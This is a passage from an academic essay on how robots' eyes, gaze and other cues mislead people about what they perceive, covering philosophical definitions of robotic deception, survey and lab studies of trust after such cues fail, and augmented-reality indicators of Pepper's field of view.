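The intention-based definition has a different weakness, in that designers can escape it too easily. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes building humanlike features into a machine, which it calls anthropomimesis, from observers attributing human traits to it. A designer who paints eyes on a robot intends the first but can sincerely deny intending the second, even while knowing that most people will make that attribution. The philosopher Andreas Matthias describes such deceptions as foreseen but not intended.

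An effect-based definition avoids speculation about designers but requires evidence about what users believe, and that evidence is often missing. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviewed 26 studies and found too little evidence to say which design cues lead to deception. It also distinguishes deception from emotional engagement. A woman who strokes Paro and talks to it may believe that it is alive, or she may simply enjoy it, and a video of her would look the same either way.

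People who agree on what deception is can still disagree about when it is wrong. Sorell and Draper think it is wrong when it manipulates someone for the deceiver's benefit. Robert Sparrow thinks people have a duty to see the world as it is, so he considers even a comforting illusion about a robot wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey look at the consequences, and one risk they describe concerns what a robot can perceive. A robot minding a child might need to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster. A parent who sees the robot's eyes follow the child could easily conclude that it can tell the difference, and that mistake would be just as dangerous if the robot's designers meant well.

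### Danaher's three types

John Danaher's definition falls between the other two. In *Robot Betrayal*, he proposes that a robot deceives people when it uses a signal, such as a remark or a look, in a way that violates their usual expectations of that signal and serves an ulterior purpose. The purpose can belong to the robot or to someone else, such as a company that wants data about its customers. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether robots have intentions, but it excludes innocent design errors.

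The definition also covers signals that are literally true. Danaher adapts it from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who list among the forms of deception "paltering", or using an irrelevant truth to distract someone. An example would be a label reading "No cameras in these eyes" on a robot with a camera in its forehead.

Danaher then divides robotic deception into three types by what the signal is about.

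- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give a healthy patient a false impression of illness to sell a treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks. A robot might appear to look at someone although it can't see.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording them.

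The types can overlap. When ChatGPT told a blind user that there was a staircase behind her, the remark was wrong about the building and also suggested that the software had seen behind her. By Danaher's definition, it was probably a mistake rather than a deception, because it served no obvious ulterior purpose.

A cue that overstates what a robot or interface can perceive can produce superficial state deception, and a cue that understates it can produce hidden state deception. A missing cue is harder to classify because Danaher's definition requires a signal. An unlit lamp on camera glasses is a signal of sorts, since people have learned that the lamp comes on during recording. A recorder that never had a lamp gives no signal unless something else about it, such as a teddy-bear shape, suggests that it can't record.

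### Why Danaher defends superficial signals

Critics of social robots worry most about simulated feeling. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argues that a robot which laughs, cries or expresses concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Danaher replies that such signals usually aren't deceptive. His argument depends on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which concerns what evidence people need before they may treat a robot as having some inner state.

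The argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Danaher's partner can know that Danaher loves her only from how he behaves. Danaher thinks other kinds of evidence, such as what a creature is made of or whether it has a brain, can't overrule behaviour. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and nobody treats their feelings as fake. If behaviour is good enough evidence of their feelings, Danaher sees no reason to dismiss it in a robot just because the robot is made of metal.

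A robot's expression of affection therefore isn't deceptive just because a robot makes it. People should judge whether it is genuine by whether the robot's other behaviour is consistent with it and by how much of the behaviour that usually goes with affection the robot shows. Danaher claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

Danaher applies the same test to sight. Painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. A person should check whether the robot can describe how they look, name the colours they are wearing or follow them around the room with its gaze.

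### Hidden abilities and betrayal

Danaher takes hidden state deception much more seriously, and for social robots he compares it to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a purchase, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations are based on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what the relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

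A company that sells a robot as a companion invites the owner to form a close relationship with it. The robot might then secretly send recordings to the company, a third party to that relationship. Danaher argues that this is worse than the same surveillance by a plain device, because the robot's friendly behaviour has built up trust that the recording violates. Danaher also suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, as one might ask about the love letters that Cyrano de Bergerac writes for another man to send.

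Danaher acknowledges the irony that the betrayal argument works only if a robot's friendly signals can create a real relationship, so anyone who thinks all robot friendship is fake can't use it. Coggins (2025) argues that robots can't be friends because friends have to communicate honestly about their own lives, which robots can't do. If Coggins is right, secret recording by a companion robot is still a deception by Danaher's definition, but it isn't a betrayal by the robot.

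The larger problem with the betrayal argument is that many of the people machines record have no relationship with them. Danaher treats even our relationship with a café's coffee-making robot as a thin one, where a contract or user agreement sets most of the duties. A visitor in somebody else's living room or a passer-by in front of camera glasses hasn't agreed to a contract at all. The argument explains why an owner might feel especially hurt, but it doesn't cover strangers, who have the fewest ways to find out what a machine is doing.

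### Musiał's objection

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour alone can never settle whether a signal is genuine. In an example adapted from the paper, Ben shows Anna every sign of love but won't marry her, so she concludes that he doesn't mean it. They separate, and Ben behaves the same way towards Clara, who is sure that he loves her. Anna and Clara see the same behaviour but reach opposite conclusions because they explain his refusal to marry differently.

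One of them may be wrong, but showing which one would require an explanation of Ben's behaviour, not just a longer list of the things he does. Danaher's tests of consistency and completeness also require an explanation, because nobody can say whether a robot's behaviour is complete without first deciding which behaviour matters and why.

Musiał therefore recommends looking for the best explanation of all the relevant evidence, including what the designers intended and what the machine is made of. Smids had already made a similar argument about robots' moral status in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020). According to Musiał, Danaher accepted that people may reason from behaviour to its best explanation, but still held that behaviour provides enough evidence.

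Musiał's alternative is too general to settle any particular case. It includes no criteria for deciding which evidence is relevant or for choosing between rival explanations of a robot's apparent love. This gap is serious for feelings but hardly matters for a camera, because an engineer can usually find out which explanation is correct.

### Does the argument work for cameras?

Danaher's defence of superficial signals starts from the idea that feelings are private, but people can check whether a robot has a working camera. They can read its specifications, open its casing, or unplug a cable and see whether the picture disappears. When a robot's eyes suggest that it can see, its hardware makes that suggestion true or false, and inspecting the hardware gives better evidence than watching how the robot behaves.

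The argument gets stronger as the question moves from sensing to understanding. Whether a robot is attending to someone depends on its software, and a programmer can log which face the tracker has selected. It is harder to tell from a robot's internal workings whether it has understood what it sees, especially if it runs on a large neural network. The most practical test is to change what is in front of the camera and see whether the robot's answers change correctly. This tests behaviour, much as Danaher recommends, but it goes well beyond watching how the robot acts because the tester also controls what the robot receives.

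Danaher could reply that a customer in a shop can't open the robot or read its logs, so its behaviour is the best evidence the customer has. A customer who sees the robot's gaze following people may therefore reasonably believe that it can see. This is correct, but it doesn't defend the designer, because a skilled deceiver also gives people good reasons for a false belief. If a robot appears to have feelings, Danaher can argue that its designer is no better placed than anyone else to know whether it has them, but the designer does know whether it has a camera.

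Cues about perception also don't fit Danaher's ranking of the types of deception, which treats hidden abilities as the serious problem. Trusting a robot's apparent affection may lead to disappointment, but a pedestrian who trusts a car's apparent awareness may be hit, as some people in the Leeds simulator were when a car's light wrongly signalled that it would yield. Danaher's theory can classify such a light as deceptive if it serves some ulterior end, because it is inconsistent with the car's other behaviour. But the inconsistency appears only when the car fails to slow down, which may be too late for the pedestrian to react.

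Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel offer a different defence of humanlike cues, which Danaher discusses. They argue that people respond to emotional cues immediately, without forming any belief about what is going on inside the robot, so the cues don't give them a false belief. On their view, a cue should be judged by whether it helps the person and the robot coordinate. People may respond to a smile without forming such a belief. But a person who nods at a robot instead of speaking, because its head is turned towards them, is relying on its ability to see the nod. If it can't, the cue fails by Damiano and Dumouchel's own standard, because the person and the robot don't coordinate.

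### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), legal scholar Margot Kaminski and roboticists Rueben, Smart and Grimm argue that home robots will cause three kinds of privacy problem: data privacy, boundary management and social or relational problems. Grossman explains them for general readers in *Block that metaphor* (2018). A robot can carry its sensors around the house and collect more than a speaker on a shelf. It may have abilities that people don't know about and so don't guard against, such as watching them while its eyes point elsewhere. It can also exploit social habits, so that people tell it more than they would if they understood the situation.

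Kaminski and her colleagues propose honest anthropomorphism as one of five design principles. Its opposite, dishonest anthropomorphism, is humanlike design that misleads people by exploiting how they ordinarily read faces and bodies. People know that someone who has turned away can't see them, so they relax or change their clothes. This habit still protects them if a robot turns its head away and its camera turns too or switches off, but it exposes them if a second camera keeps recording. Giving a robot a face can therefore be honest design, provided that what people read from the face is true.

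In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea into a taxonomy of the basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. The paper draws on boundary management theory, which concerns how people control what others can find out about them, and on philosophical work on perception and prediction. In Danaher's summary of their reasoning, humanlike features automatically trigger expectations about what a robot will do, and a robot with hidden nonhuman abilities, such as infrared vision, can easily violate them. People who don't know about an ability can't protect themselves from it. Leong and Selinger therefore want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

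Danaher complains that "dishonest anthropomorphism" lumps together abilities that a robot falsely appears to have and abilities that its design hides. The complaint is fair, because the two cause different problems. People who overestimate a robot rely on help that won't come, while those who underestimate it reveal things they would have kept to themselves. The broad term still has some use for engineers, because both problems come from a mismatch between the robot's appearance and its sensors.

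The term also leaves out misleading cues that aren't humanlike, such as an indicator light that stays dark during recording. The light deceives bystanders in much the same way as a robot's averted eyes. According to Grossman, when Leong and Selinger presented a draft in 2018, someone suggested focusing on abuse instead of dishonesty, since laws already bar unfair and deceptive practices.

### Are robots like puppets?

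All of these positions assume that people take a robot's face at least half seriously. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argued in 2023 that people instead treat social robots as depictions of social agents, much as they treat puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A child who talks to a frog glove puppet is aware at once of the cloth on a hand, the figure that represents a frog, and the talking frog of the story. The child can argue with the frog without believing that the cloth is alive.

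If people see robots in this way, painted eyes are no more deceptive than a puppet's. The view also explains some behaviour that otherwise looks confused. Calo notes that people react to figures such as Ms. Dewey, a woman on the screen of a Microsoft search site, as if someone were present, although they know that nobody is. On Clark and Fischer's account, they needn't hold contradictory beliefs, because they are responding to what they know is a character.

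Not everyone will distinguish between the levels. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people who know something about robotics can enjoy a robot as they would a magic show, while looking for clues to how the trick works. They think very young children and older people with cognitive impairments are less likely to do this, and the patients who gave up their beds for a doll weren't enjoying it as a show.

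Even an adult who knows that a robot's character is pretend can be wrong about the robot's camera. Knowing that an actor is only playing a blind man doesn't tell the audience how well he can see. Similarly, a robot's character may see, sleep or look away, but this doesn't tell people what the machine's own sensors can detect. The question doesn't arise with a puppet, because a puppet has no sensors.

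Treating a robot as a depiction can lead people to assume wrongly that it can't see. The viewer who thought that Apple's lamp was only pretending to look at some notes had concluded that its head held no camera, when in fact it had one. A person who regards a robot's eyes as make-believe may feel free to undress in front of it. Clark and Fischer's view is therefore a good answer to the charge that a robot's face deceives people about its feelings, but not to the charge that it deceives them about whether the robot is recording.

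### Degrees of deception

Steven Umbrello and Simone Natale place deception on a continuum from banal to strong. Banal deception is Natale's term for the everyday illusions that help make a technology easy to use, such as the personality of a voice assistant. According to the summary in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), systems differ in how far their humanlike presentation misleads users about what they are. Painted eyes would belong near the banal end of this scale.

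Babel and colleagues propose four levels of their own, based on what a system claims about itself. Agency here means acting independently towards a goal, and selfhood means having a lasting identity with emotions and desires.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When Babel and colleagues might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Neither humanlikeness nor agency | A robot vacuum cleaner | Machinelike systems, such as drones |
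| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | As the standard for most uses |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning |
| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I will miss you if you die", said to prevent a suicide | Only in rare cases, such as life-or-death situations |

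Their account of deception is not entirely consistent. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something known to be untrue, but they also count unintentional humanlike design. They could resolve this by adopting the definition of Sharkey and Sharkey, whose call for a more detailed treatment of deception they broadly support.

The levels are useful for judging how human a machine is made to seem, but they are a poor guide to what it hides. A robot vacuum cleaner that films people in their bathrooms is at level 0 as long as it looks and acts like a machine. A robot that closes its eyes, says "I am just a robot" and keeps recording could be at level 1, which Babel and colleagues recommend as the norm. The reminder is true, but it might make people less careful because it suggests that nobody is watching. A scale for deception about perception would have to measure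 how wrong people are about a machine's sensors, whether or not the machine looks human.

### Four cases

The table applies four of the positions to cases that designers could face. The shop robot in the first case has no camera, and the robot in the last case tracks people with a laser scanner.

| Case | Deception requires intention | A false belief is enough | Danaher | Depiction view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
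| Painted eyes on a shop robot | Only if someone wants customers to think it sees | Yes, for customers who think so | Rarely, because paint is poor evidence of sight | No, they are like a puppet's eyes |
| Cameras placed away from the eyes | Not if the reason was practical | Yes, about where the cameras are | Only if the face serves to conceal them | The eyes are pretend, the cameras real |
| Eyes that close while recording continues | Only if someone wants people to think it has stopped | Yes, for people who think it has stopped | Yes, if it serves an ulterior end, and a betrayal if the robot is a companion | The sleep is pretend, the recording real |
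| A head that follows people without vision | Only if someone wants people to think it sees | Yes, for people who think so | Not until other behaviour contradicts it | The look is pretend, the tracking real |

The painted eyes are the most innocent of the four in an ordinary shop, where little depends on whether the robot can see. That changes if the owner hopes the eyes will deter thieves, because the owner then intends people to believe falsely that the robot can see, as with a dummy security camera. Many people would still accept this deception because it mainly misleads people planning to steal. But a customer who collapses in front of the robot and waits for it to call for help would be relying on the same false belief in a way the owner never intended.

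Pepper is an example of the second case. The position of its cameras harms hardly anyone except a person who covers its eyes to avoid being filmed. Whether Danaher would call this hidden state deception depends on why the cameras are there. If a manufacturer put them there because customers felt less watched when they couldn't find the lens, the placement would serve an ulterior end, and the robot would be deceptive even though its design was the same.

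The closing eyes are the most serious case, yet under the intention-based definition they could fail to count as deception by the manufacturer. An animator might add a sleeping face because it looks charming, a second team might keep the camera running so that the robot can wake up when someone waves, and a third might decide to store the video, all without wanting anyone to believe that recording had stopped. Danaher's definition applies only if the mismatch serves an ulterior end, which would be hard to show unless the company gained something from the recordings. Sharkey and Sharkey's approach handles the case best. People will ordinarily take closed eyes to mean that the robot can't see them. That belief is false and exposes them to harm, and any of the three teams should have foreseen it.

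Surveys such as *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* can show how people judge examples of Danaher's types of deception, but the belief about the closed eyes would still be false even if most respondents didn't mind.

The robot with the moving head is the hardest to classify because its cue is partly accurate. Its head correctly shows that it has sensed a person and where they are standing. The cue misleads only people who also conclude that the robot can see their face or what they are holding. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* lists a gaze that follows people among the signs that a robot can see, so someone who has read it carefully might be more likely to make this mistake.

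Danaher's other tests would help. Suppose that 80% of robots whose heads follow people use a camera, and that a robot with a camera names the colour of a visitor's shirt correctly 95% of the time, while one without a camera has to guess among ten colours. A correct answer should raise the visitor's confidence that the robot can see from 80% to

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97%,

and a wrong answer should lower it to about 18%. One question about a shirt is therefore worth more than any amount of being followed around by a head that would follow people either way. But few visitors will think of asking, and a robot that doesn't talk can't answer. The manufacturer could settle the matter for all of them with a sentence on the robot's chest.

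## How do people judge a machine whose cues misled them?

Someone who finds out that a robot's closed eyes hid a running camera may condemn whoever is responsible, stop relying on the robot, or both. For example, a hotel guest may be furious about a cleaning robot's camera and still let the robot clean, while a customer may stop asking a shop robot for directions without thinking that anyone did wrong. Studies of condemnation have mainly used written stories, while studies of reliance have used videos and, less often, real robots.

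### Three stories about robots

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, wrote one story for each of Danaher's three types of deception. They recruited 507 people online and analysed the answers of 498, each of whom had read one story.

In the first story, a robot cleans a holiday home. The guest, Alex, has read about a string of robberies nearby but could not cancel the booking. The robot gives no sign that it does anything but clean, and Alex doesn't know that it records video as it works, even when Alex is in the house.

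In the second, researchers place a robot in a home goods shop to see how the staff adjust to it. The robot has no feelings. While it helps a worker called Anita carry a couch, it says it will be sore tomorrow and complains about the pay. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

In the third, a care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but tells her he will be home soon.

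Readers rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from -100 to 100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether it was deceptive at all, and could answer "not sure".

| Story | Danaher's type | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Gave a common justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot films a guest | Hidden state | -74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 (73%) | 38 (24%) |
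| Shop robot complains of soreness | Superficial state | -39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 (55%) | 45 (27%) |
| Care robot lies to a patient | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 (55%) | 98 (58%) |

(These groups add up to 496, two short of the reported total.)

Readers found the shop robot and the care robot about equally deceptive, yet on average they disapproved of the shop robot and approved of the care robot. Approval therefore depends on more than how deceptive a robot seems. Most of those who justified the care robot's lie said that it spared Maria pain or prevented harm, whereas the shop robot's complaint about soreness left a person to do its work. Readers also disagreed widely about the lie. The standard deviation of their approval ratings was 59 points, so many must have disapproved.

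The strong reaction to the filming fits Danaher's view that hidden abilities are the more serious problem. It fits his definition less well, because the definition requires a signal, such as averted eyes, an unlit lamp or a reassuring remark, and the story includes none. Nearly three-quarters of readers still called the robot deceptive. They may count silence about a camera as deception, or may have assumed that somebody meant to hide the camera.

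When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively, 111 of the 161 people who read about the filming named the property's owner or manager, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the shop story, where the robot complained of sore muscles, 123 of 166 readers named nobody else. Only one named the researchers, although they had put the robot in the shop and its conversation was meant to win over the staff. Readers may have looked for a culprit more often in the filming story because it is easier to see who benefits from a recording than from a complaint about sore muscles. If so, designers can expect little blame for a robot's false remarks, even when they wrote them.

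Rosero and colleagues also predicted that readers would be unsure about the soreness more often than about the other cases, because philosophers disagree about simulated feelings. But 38 readers of the soreness story were unsure, as were 38 readers of the lie story and 32 of the filming story.

### What the stories cannot separate

The three stories differ in setting, stakes and who benefits, as well as in the type of deception. The ranking might have been different if the camera had caught a burglar in Alex's room, or if the complaint had led to a rest that Anita badly needed. Indeed, 23 readers justified the filming by citing the robberies or safety. Rosero and colleagues recommend writing scenarios that researchers can adapt to all three types of deception with small changes.

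Some readers may also have been judging something other than the intended deception. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, 97 of the 161 readers of the filming story (60%) explicitly named the recording, and 120 of the 166 readers of the shop story (72%) named the robot's expressions of pain.

The most important limit is that none of the robots has cues that falsely suggest it can see or hear. The cleaning robot's cues conceal an ability to see, so that result applies to understating cues, but the shop robot's cues overstate what it feels, not what it perceives. The survey is therefore not evidence that people mind overstating cues less when the cues concern perception, and a pedestrian misled into the road by a car's light has more reason to complain than Anita does.

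A fairer comparison would keep the place and the harm the same. In one version, a hotel guest leaves a wallet in front of a robot whose eyes seem to watch it. The robot has no camera, and a thief takes 200 dollars. In the other, a robot with closed eyes records the guest typing a bank code, and a thief uses the recording to take 200 dollars. If readers still condemned the second robot more, the type of deception would be much more likely to be the reason.

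Readers also learned the truth from the narrator, while Alex never finds out. The survey therefore measures how people judge a deception they already know about, not how they react to discovering one. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Rosero told AIhub that such studies are a baseline that further experiments could confirm or dispute.

### Expecting too much

Most research on how people react when they discover a robot's limits covers any robot that turns out to be less able than they expected, whether or not its design was deceptive. *Warning* (Schramm, Dufault and Young, 2020) offers a framework for describing the gap between expected and actual ability, but reports no experiment. People may be disappointed when they notice the gap, or keep trusting the robot too much if they don't.

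Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, explain that because certain skills go together in people, someone who sees a robot use one of them assumes that it has the others. Their example is a robot that can tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A parent may be disappointed to read about this limit in a manual, but has been harmed by misplaced trust if they learn of it from an accident.

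In two studies with 674 participants, Kwon, Jung and Knepper (2016) examined how people form and adjust expectations of a robot's abilities. Both the robot's appearance and its behaviour influenced what people thought it could do. They conclude that giving a robot more social skills can unintentionally raise expectations beyond its real abilities.

Appearance may matter less for perception than for other abilities. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024), in *Singing the Body Electric*, analysed ratings of 165 robots from still pictures, with about 30 people rating each robot. On a scale from -3 to 3, guessing the overall average for every robot would typically be off by about 0.5 points for expected perception and 1.2 points for expected ability to touch and handle things. People seem to have expected fairly similar senses from very different bodies. They may apply one template to all robots,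 or they may not know and choose a middling answer.

High expectations of a robot may lead people to judge it more harshly. In *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010), Paepcke and Takayama gave 24 people either high or low expectations of one of two robot pets, a dinosaur called Pleo or a dog called AIBO. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robots as more competent, although high expectations could have raised ratings if people saw what they expected to see. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only about 12 people were at each level of expectation.

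A much larger study, *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same pattern. It used videos of Pepper and of Furhat, a stationary robot with a face projected from behind. In the flattering videos, the robots served or questioned restaurant customers without a mistake. In the unflattering ones, they misunderstood people, broke social rules and shut down partway through. Among 200 viewers, the flattering videos raised ratings of what the robots could perceive and interpret, including by sight and hearing, from 2.85 to 4.0 out of 7 for Furhat and from 2.71 to 3.71 for Pepper.

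Another 415 people watched one of these videos, then a second in which the same robot made mistakes in a museum. It faced the wrong way while speaking and talked over someone. Pepper also dropped an object, and Furhat's speech became unintelligible. When the robot didn't explain its mistakes, people who had first seen it do well rated its perception and expressiveness no differently from people who had first seen it do badly.

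Seeing the robot fail seems to have affected people's ratings more than their expectations did. But the group with low expectations watched the robot fail in two videos, while the other group watched only one. The extra failure could have lowered the first group's ratings as much as disappointment lowered the second group's. Yadollahi and colleagues also planned their sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a modest one.

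In half of the museum videos, the robot apologised and gave a reason, such as a problem with its camera. Viewers with low expectations were slightly more satisfied with Furhat's explanations than those with high expectations (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5, p = .03). Expectations made no significant difference for Pepper. Yadollahi and colleagues also report that explanations raised ratings of Furhat's perception, which would be odd because the robot was admitting that it had failed to perceive someone. Their overall comparison of the four groups was not significant (p = .23), so the increase may be due to chance.

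### A robot that nods and then interrupts

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people sitting opposite a real robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it used the same script but stayed motionless.

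Each man had three sessions with the robot. They chatted, and then the robot tried to change his mind about which item would be most useful on a desert island and about his ranking of five paintings. The robot made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad arguments.

Nodding and saying "uh-huh" are perception cues because they suggest that the robot is following what someone says. But the robot interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves, which suggested that it wasn't following. The experiment is therefore close to a test of what happens when people find out that a robot wasn't listening, although the hidden operator could presumably hear them well and was only pretending to mishear.

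Trust fell sharply for both robots, and the robot's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. Krueger concludes that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one" for its mistakes, but the evidence for this is less direct than his wording suggests. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors.

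With the expressive robot, activity rose in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. Men with more oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less followed its advice less often. These links between oxytocin, trust and behaviour appeared only with the expressive robot, in analyses that the researchers call exploratory. They suggest that trust and behaviour were more closely linked in that group, but they don't show that trust fell further.

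The loss of influence is also hard to interpret because the robot's arguments had got worse. People can ignore a bad argument for taking a useless item to a desert island without losing trust in whoever made it. The errors also always came last in the main experiment, when the men may have been tired of being persuaded. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses with a varied order gave slight support for the same pattern.

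How people behave towards a robot depends on more than how much they trust it. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that deceptive robots in games have made players more suspicious but also more amused and engaged. Being fooled is part of the fun in a game, so these results are weak evidence of how someone would react to finding a camera in the bedroom.

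### Does trust recover?

One failure can leave trust in a robot lower than before it did anything. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a delivery and looked glad about it, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reaches a similar conclusion about robots that don't look human.

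The order of failures also affects trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), trust fell more sharply when a severe failure followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one, perhaps because the mild failure had led people to expect only small problems. Ratings of the robot's intelligence showed little sign of this effect. A person who has only seen a robot face the wrong way might therefore lose more trust when it fails to notice a child on the stairs than someone who has already seen it fail badly.

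Telling people about a robot's limits beforehand may reduce the damage from a failure. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) found this effect in an online study with 317 participants, who judged a scenario and had no robot in front of them.

The reason for the failure also affects whether people forgive it. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner led people into a hazard. Trust recovered in every respect if the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but if it explained that it had seen the risk and chosen the fastest route anyway, people regained confidence in its ability and not in its goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

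This fits the survey, in which readers condemned the filming most and usually blamed an owner who could have chosen otherwise. It also gives companies a reason to describe a deliberate choice as an error. A manufacturer whose robot records with its eyes closed will probably be judged less harshly if it calls this an oversight, and customers can't easily check whether that's true.

According to Pagliarani and colleagues' summary, research on automation suggests that trust recovers slowly after bad experiences. In the Leeds simulator, however, pedestrians' trust in a car's light largely recovered one trial after a false signal. The next car's light was accurate, and pedestrians could confirm this when the car slowed down. The owner of a robot that recorded in secret can't confirm by looking that it has stopped, because its camera looks the same whether or not it is recording.

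Even fully regaining trust in a robot may be a mistake if people trust the wrong ability. Pagliarani and colleagues borrow the term "specificity" for whether trust is tied to the right function at the right moment. Someone who learns that a robot can't see a nod should stop nodding at it but has no reason to doubt its hearing. A single trust rating can't show whether people make this distinction, and Pagliarani and colleagues note that researchers have relied almost entirely on one-off ratings after brief encounters.

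## Which designs give people accurate beliefs?

Designers can try to correct people's beliefs about what a robot perceives by changing its body, adding a signal, explaining the robot in words or letting people watch it work. Few researchers have tested whether these methods give people accurate beliefs. Most researchers have asked which designs people like or trust, but people can trust a signal that is wrong.

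### Marking the edges of a robot's view

Wang and colleagues tested people's beliefs about what a Pepper robot could see. They asked 41 people to build a model aeroplane with parts and tools from a table in front of the robot. For each of four items, participants had to judge whether Pepper could see it. If they thought so, they asked Pepper to hand over the item. If not, they said they would get it themselves. The experimenters never told participants whether their judgements were right.

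Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The headset showed either one of four indicators of Pepper's field of view or none. The four were deeper eye sockets, which made the eyes look sunken; blocks beside the eyes, like a horse's blinkers; extended blocks, which ran as panels from the sides of the eyes to the table; and upright blocks on the table at the edges of what the camera covered.

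Each person made one judgement without an indicator, one with the sockets, one with the blocks beside the eyes, and one with either the extended blocks or the blocks on the table. The counts below follow from the published percentages. The intervals are rough because they were calculated as if each judgement came from a different person.

| Indicator | Correct judgements | Gain over no indicator, in points (95% interval) | Average time to decide |
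|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | | 9.6 seconds |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 20 (1 to 38) | 11.0 seconds |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5 (−15 to 25) | 9.5 seconds |
| Extended blocks | 17 of 21 (81%) | 15 (−7 to 37) | 6.6 seconds |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 29 (12 to 47) | 11.4 seconds |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all four indicators improved accuracy, but their follow-up tests compared each design with 50%, the score expected from guessing. Compared with no indicator, the blocks on the table clearly helped and the sockets probably did. The blocks beside the eyes may have made no difference, as Wang and colleagues concede in their discussion.

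A coin toss is also too low a bar. Pepper could always see two of the four items, could never see one, and could see the other half of the time. If the items were evenly spread across the designs, a person who assumed that Pepper saw the whole table would have been right

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%

of the time. People without an indicator scored 66%, so many of them may have been making that assumption. A person who made it would also get at least 17 of 21 judgements right about 6% of the time, so the result for the extended blocks is only weak evidence that they helped.

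The participants were 18 to 30 years old and came from one university, and more than half had experience with augmented reality. Other people might find the indicators harder to read.

### How deep to set an eye

A sunken eye can't see far to the side because the edges of the socket get in the way. Wang and colleagues used this to calculate how deep Pepper's sockets should look. They drew a line from the centre of the eyeball past each edge of the socket, then moved the eyeball back until the angle between the lines was 54.4 degrees, the same as the colour camera's. For a socket of width *w*, this gives

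depth = *w* / (2 tan 27.2°) ≈ 0.97*w*.

In a socket four centimetres wide, the centre of the eyeball would sit about 3.9 centimetres behind the opening. The camera's vertical angle of view is only 44.6 degrees, so the opening should be about 80% as high as it is wide. A round socket would suggest that Pepper can see more of a tall set of shelves than it can.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the sockets worked because people could imagine looking out of them. If so, the design relies on people's habit of treating a robot's eyes like their own. But it may also strengthen their mistaken belief that Pepper's colour cameras are in its eyes.

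A manufacturer could build such sockets in plastic, so nobody would need a headset. The sockets would turn with the head, so they would stay accurate when the robot looked elsewhere. They would become inaccurate if a later version had a different camera. For example, the sockets would need to be about half as deep to match the 90.6-degree depth cameras behind Pepper's eyes.

### An indicator that people read backwards

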